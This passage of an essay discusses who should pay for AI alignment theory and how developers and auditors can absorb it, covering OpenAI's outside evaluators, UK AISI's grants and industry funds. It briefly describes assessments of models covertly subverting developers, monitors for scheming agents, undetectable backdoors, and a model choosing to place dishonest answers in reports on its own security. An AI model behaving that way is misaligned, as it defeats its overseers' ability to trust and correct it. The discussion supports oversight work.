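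A developer can also get outsiders to check its safety cases. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in total. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see unreleased models, source code and training data, and talk to the staff responsible. This is much more access than an ordinary consultant gets, and it shows that a developer can share such secrets with people it does not employ.

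Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. It will also assess whether strong tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Theory is most relevant to the question about training, because that question concerns what the rewards favour as well as what the models have done so far. The other questions depend mostly on experiments and records.

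Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is a pilot, and thezvi considers it weaker than Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Unless OpenAI extends the agreement, Apollo's team will leave after four months and take its knowledge of the company's graders with it. If a theorem published after that undermined a safety case, somebody else would have to notice.

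## What should developers pay for, and what should outside funders pay for?

Arrow's argument gives outside funders a reason to pay for theory that any company can use. Checking a theorem against one developer's graders mostly helps that developer, so by the same argument the developer should pay for it. In practice the costs are harder to divide, because developers may hire fewer theorists than would be best for the public, and outside funders can't easily make up the difference.

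| Arrangement | Who pays | Steps of absorption it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders fund theory, and the developer employs people to use it | Outside funders pay for the theory, the developer for the salaries | All three, if the developer hires |
| Outsiders also fund translation into code and experiments | Outside funders, except for the developer's own final tests | Assimilation, and the parts of application that don't depend on secrets |
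| Developers pay into a common fund | Developers, usually with governments or foundations | Very little, unless their staff work with the researchers |
| Outside researchers get paid time, model access or a place inside a developer | The developer provides access, and either side can pay the researcher | Mostly application, and recognition while the researcher is there |

### Grants for theory, salaries for the people who use it

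The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. New contributors brought total funding to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

The Project funds both experiments and theory, and the theory is unusually specific. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open problems that a mathematician could start on directly. One is to cut the computation that the estimator needs in prover-estimator debate. Another is to define honesty as something weaker than correctness, so that a debate would at least return a model's best guess on questions nobody can settle. In one funded project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system's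 behaviour adapts to its users, and what changes if its designers make it forget things.

Applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project have to consider who will use their work. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: a proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and its team should be able to deliver it. An actionable proposal should outline how the researchers will share their findings or how others might apply them, and consider what industry or regulators need. An applicant could probably meet this criterion by planning to publish papers and hold a workshop, even if no developer had agreed to read the results.

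It is too early to judge most of the projects. UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AISI, 2025) recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, so some may run into 2028. Future funding is also uncertain. Ministers promised a second round for summer 2026 in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI has since written in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

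OpenAI favours this division of labour. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds. That is a good reason to let outsiders produce theory, but it leaves open who inside OpenAI will use it. If a developer hires nobody to do this, it may not read the theory that outsiders produce.

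Developers may also hire away the people whom outsiders fund. A foundation might support a theorist for three years and then lose her to a company that pays several times as much. The grant isn't necessarily wasted, because hiring is one of the main ways companies gain knowledge, as the effect of new PhD graduates on corporate research suggests. If she checks safety cases in her new job, the foundation has paid for some of the developer's absorptive capacity, but if she makes models more capable, it has subsidised the developer's recruitment.

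Contract terms can limit a funder's financial loss when a researcher leaves. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears and signs its agreements with the host institution. If a researcher moves to another university during a project, the agreement ends. This saves the unspent money but doesn't replace the researcher. Training more theorists than developers want to hire would help more. Alignment Project grants can pay for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, although not for a full four-year PhD. Public bodies also lose people to employers other than developers. Geoffrey Irving, named in a 2025 UK AISI job advertisement as the leader of its alignment research, has since moved to Resolution.

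### Translation into code and experiments

Outside funders can also pay someone to turn theorems into something a developer can run. The Alignment Project already does some of this. It accepts code, simulations and prototypes as results, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that it started with £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services.

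One of its grants shows what translation can involve. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach with today's optimisers, the procedures that adjust its weights during training. Eva Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With the grant, Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test it at a larger scale and see whether they can steer training towards aligned solutions. A developer could learn a good deal from the results without following how the optimiser was derived.

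But an outside team has to build for a typical developer, because it doesn't know how any particular developer trains its models. It may also lack people who know both the theory and the engineering. The Alignment Project doesn't pay for training and development, because it thinks teams should already have the skills they need, so a group of pure mathematicians would have to recruit an engineer. Somebody also has to keep the code working as models change after the grant ends.

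Public money for translation can also fund work that a rich company would have done itself. A funder can reduce this risk by paying for general tools and leaving each developer to pay for adapting them to its own systems. For the hypothetical grader, the outside funder would pay for the program that tests graders, and the developer would pay for the graded examples and the engineer's time.

Investors are another possible source of money. Non-profit and academic applicants to the Alignment Project typically receive grants, but companies may receive investment in exchange for shares. A start-up could then sell translated theory to developers, so those who use the theory would eventually pay for it. However, a start-up needs customers who recognise the value of what it sells, so it would struggle to sell to developers that see no reason to hire theorists. It may also face more limits on what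 it can publish.

The Project's licence could help with both kinds of applicant. Grant recipients own what they create, but the Project can use it for free anywhere in the world and pass that right on to others. In principle, the Project could let a developer or regulator use a tool even if the inventor later tried to charge for it.

### Common funds and independence

A common fund could share the cost of research that helps every developer. Suppose a project costs $2 million and would be worth $1 million to each of four developers. None would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay $500,000 and come out $500,000 ahead. But a developer that stayed out would still get the $1 million benefit for free if the other three funded the project.

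The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a fund of this kind. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the four companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first, described in the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, paid for new methods for evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier models. It covered only research on versions already deployed, which left little room for theory about systems nobody has built.

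The second round of the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on biological threats, cybersecurity and AI agents. Apollo Research's project comes closest to alignment. It studies monitors meant to detect scheming agents from their outward behaviour. Judging by the titles, none of the 11 projects is mainly alignment theory. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

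The fund has produced things that developers can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that helps test whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work on viruses. Any developer can run such a test on its own model without a theorist. This may be why companies that agree on little else can agree to fund evaluations. A theorem about debate would help only the developers that plan to use debate and can tell whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

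Developers can also contribute to a fund that somebody else runs. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic is providing computing power, and that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, sits on the advisory board. One objection to such links is that they weaken researchers' independence, since those who hope for another grant may avoid asking whether a contributor's favourite training method is unsafe.

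The rules give some grounds for this worry. The Project's guidance says that a panel independent of the experts who helped the applicants assesses the full proposals, but that each funder may also score them by its own criteria. OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence selection and only lets the Project fund more vetted projects. That is plausible for the first round, because a large pool of proposals had already been through expert review when OpenAI announced the grant. A funder that joins before a round opens would be in a stronger position to influence selection.

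Theory is somewhat less exposed to this problem than other research, because anyone with the training can check a proof regardless of who paid for it. The choice of questions is more exposed, because checking proofs doesn't reveal which questions were neglected. Avoiding developers' money may also be harder than it seems. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. A foundation whose wealth rises with AI shares doesn't take orders from developers, but its finances still depend partly on their success.

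A recent scheme in mathematics more clearly separates providing the money from deciding who gets it. According to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians Navigate* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are each contributing $5 million to a $15 million programme that helps mathematicians examine AI-assisted results and learn to use AI tools. The companies also provide models and computing, but the Simons Foundation alone manages and awards the funding. Alignment funders could copy this, although a developer that stays out of the selection learns less about the proposals and may therefore absorb less of the research. One compromise would be to let the developer's staff read and comment on proposals without voting on them.

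Anthropic may soon have much more to give away. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and mentions large donations to non-profits as one possible use. Anthropic's board can add another 2% each time the company's value grows by half. But Anthropic says it keeps its safety research in-house because the work has for-profit value as well as a public benefit. If so, Anthropic should be willing to pay for at least some theorists itself, and outside funders have less reason to pay for them.

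### Outside researchers inside developers

A developer can also bring in outside researchers for a while, as OpenAI did with Aaronson and later with Apollo. These visitors can see how graders fail, which they couldn't do through a university grant. The main drawback is that they leave, so the developer should pair each visitor with an employee who stays and can apply what the visitor learned.

Access comes in cheaper forms too. The Alignment Project can offer credits for using commercial models, which let a theorist test predictions on a released model but not inspect its training. Its grantees also discuss their work with an expert at UK AISI, typically in monthly calls. A developer could offer similar calls to a few outside projects. If a theorist who costs $1 million a year spent two days a month on this, the developer would pay roughly $100,000 a year and hear about results long before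 publication.

If an outside funder pays the visitor's salary, the developer can't reassign the visitor to product work, though it can still withdraw access. The funder should check that the developer wouldn't have paid for the same person anyway. It should also settle in advance what the visitor may publish. With the asymmetric grader, the developer could keep its grading records secret and let the visitor publish the general warning about uneven errors.

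Some critics think outsiders should not help developers at all. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that alignment techniques help companies turn AI systems into products, and that managers can move safety researchers to other work. He also thinks a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic staff and lobby politicians, even if its safety researchers have no influence.

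The concern about capabilities is serious in the case of debate, because if debate works, developers could use it to make models more capable as well as more honest. But they could do this wherever debate's theorists work, since they can read published protocols. An in-house theorist would speed up debate's use, but would also be more likely to notice when it fails. The concern therefore applies more to people who turn theory into better training methods than to people who check whether a method's assumptions hold.

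In the comments, a reader replied to Ellen that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, less careful people will take them. A staff member at 80,000 Hours also disagreed, saying that working at a developer could be the best career step for some people. Ellen answered that this treats the choice as an individual one, and that if a whole community refused and said why, it could help bring about restrictions that no single refusal would. They therefore disagree partly about whether such a boycott could succeed.

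The reader's argument is weaker for theorists than for engineers. A developer that loses a good engineer will hire another, but few people can judge a proof about debate, and a developer that gains little from its theorists may leave the post empty. In that case, a theorist who refuses the post gives up whatever influence it had. That influence varies by developer, so theorists and their funders should ask for evidence of it, such as a training run that changed after a theorist objected. They could also ask for a right to written replies to their objections, which a developer that wants theorists only for their reputation has little reason to grant.

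### Theory for regulators and auditors

Some theory is more useful to the people who check developers than to developers themselves. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when it meets a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase, and it may be impossible to detect before the trigger appears. A proof of exactly when detection is impossible would matter most to an auditor about to certify a model after inspecting its weights. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks for results of this kind, on the limits of what AI systems can hide or prove about their behaviour. A developer's in-house theorists would not help an auditor who couldn't understand such a proof.

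A guarantee is easy to misread. Suppose somebody proves that a training method produces a model that answers honestly at least 99.9% of the time. Over 100,000 answers, up to 100 could be dishonest. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute's research agenda, points out that standard learning theory treats such failures as random, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they fall. Random failures would mostly fall on unimportant questions, but a model that could choose might put all 100 in reports on its own security. An official who saw only the percentage would approve both models equally.

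UK AISI has some of the expertise to avoid this. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and its job advertisement described an alignment team with complexity theorists, game theorists and learning theorists. One member, Simon Marshall, works on how complexity theory applies to debate. The team has aimed both to fund theory and to do its own, which is how Cohen and Levinthal would expect it to build absorptive capacity. But UK AISI is a research organisation and doesn't license models, so somebody still has to pass its knowledge on to the officials and auditors who make decisions.

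Governments have the best reason to pay for this capacity, because the benefit goes to the public and a developer may prefer auditors who ask fewer questions. They could recover the cost through a fee on developers, as long as the developers have no say in whom the auditors hire.

### A procedure for grant-makers

A grant-maker who wants developers or auditors to use a piece of theory could go through four steps before paying for it.

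1. **Name the intended user.** This should be a particular team with a decision to make, since "AI developers" can't read a paper or change a training run.
2. **Find out whether anyone there can evaluate the result.** The grant-maker can send the team an existing theorem from the same field and ask which of its assumptions might fail in the team's own systems. A specific answer is a good sign. A promise to read the final paper with interest is not.
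3. **Decide what is missing.** If nobody has proved the result, pay for theory. If the theorem exists but nobody has tried it on trained models, pay for translation. If only the developer's secrets can settle whether it applies, ask for access. If nobody on the team could judge the answer, pay for a person who can, or find another user.
4. **Choose signs of uptake to check after a year.** These should be things the user did, such as running an experiment or changing a safety assessment. The grant-maker should ask the user about them directly, since researchers have a reason to overstate their own impact. Citations and friendly meetings don't count.

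A reasoned rejection shows that the user absorbed the theory, so the grant-maker should record it as a partial success, though not as uptake. The procedure also works badly for early theory, because a new idea about agents may have no user for ten years. Arrow and Nelson would both have warned against refusing to fund it for that reason. A grant-maker could set aside part of its budget for such work and ask other mathematicians to judge it.

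Suppose one team asks for £400,000 to study when pieces of evidence in an AI debate are independent. UK AISI lists this as an open problem because the known ways to make an argument stable rely on several independent pieces of evidence. If a claim starts at even odds and gets five supporting arguments, each of which would triple the odds by itself, the odds rise to 243 to 1 if the arguments are independent but only to 3 to 1 if all five repeat one source. A judge who treats the repeated arguments as independent will be far too confident.

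The debate researchers at Google DeepMind are the natural users of this work, and they can evaluate it because Brown-Cohen and Piliouras helped write the protocol. They already have a theorem, so their main need is a way to test for independence in real debates. The grant-maker should put most of the money into translation and ask Google DeepMind to contribute an employee's time and access to transcripts of its models' debates. After a year, the grant-maker should ask whether the debate team has run the test on those transcripts, and whether the results changed which questions the team considers suitable for debate.

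A second team, made up of cryptographers, asks for £300,000 to prove that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors. The intended user is a small auditing firm that inspects models for a government. When the grant-maker sends the firm an earlier theorem about backdoors, nobody there can tell whether it applies to the networks they inspect. Code wouldn't help with an impossibility proof, and the firm already has the access it needs.

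Here the grant-maker should offer the cryptographers perhaps half of what they asked for and spend the rest on a theorist who works at the firm for a year. If the firm refuses to take one, UK AISI could be the intended user instead, since it employs people who can follow the proof. After a year, the grant-maker should read the firm's certificates. If the firm still certifies that a model has no backdoors because an inspector found none, it should have a written explanation of why the proof doesn't apply.
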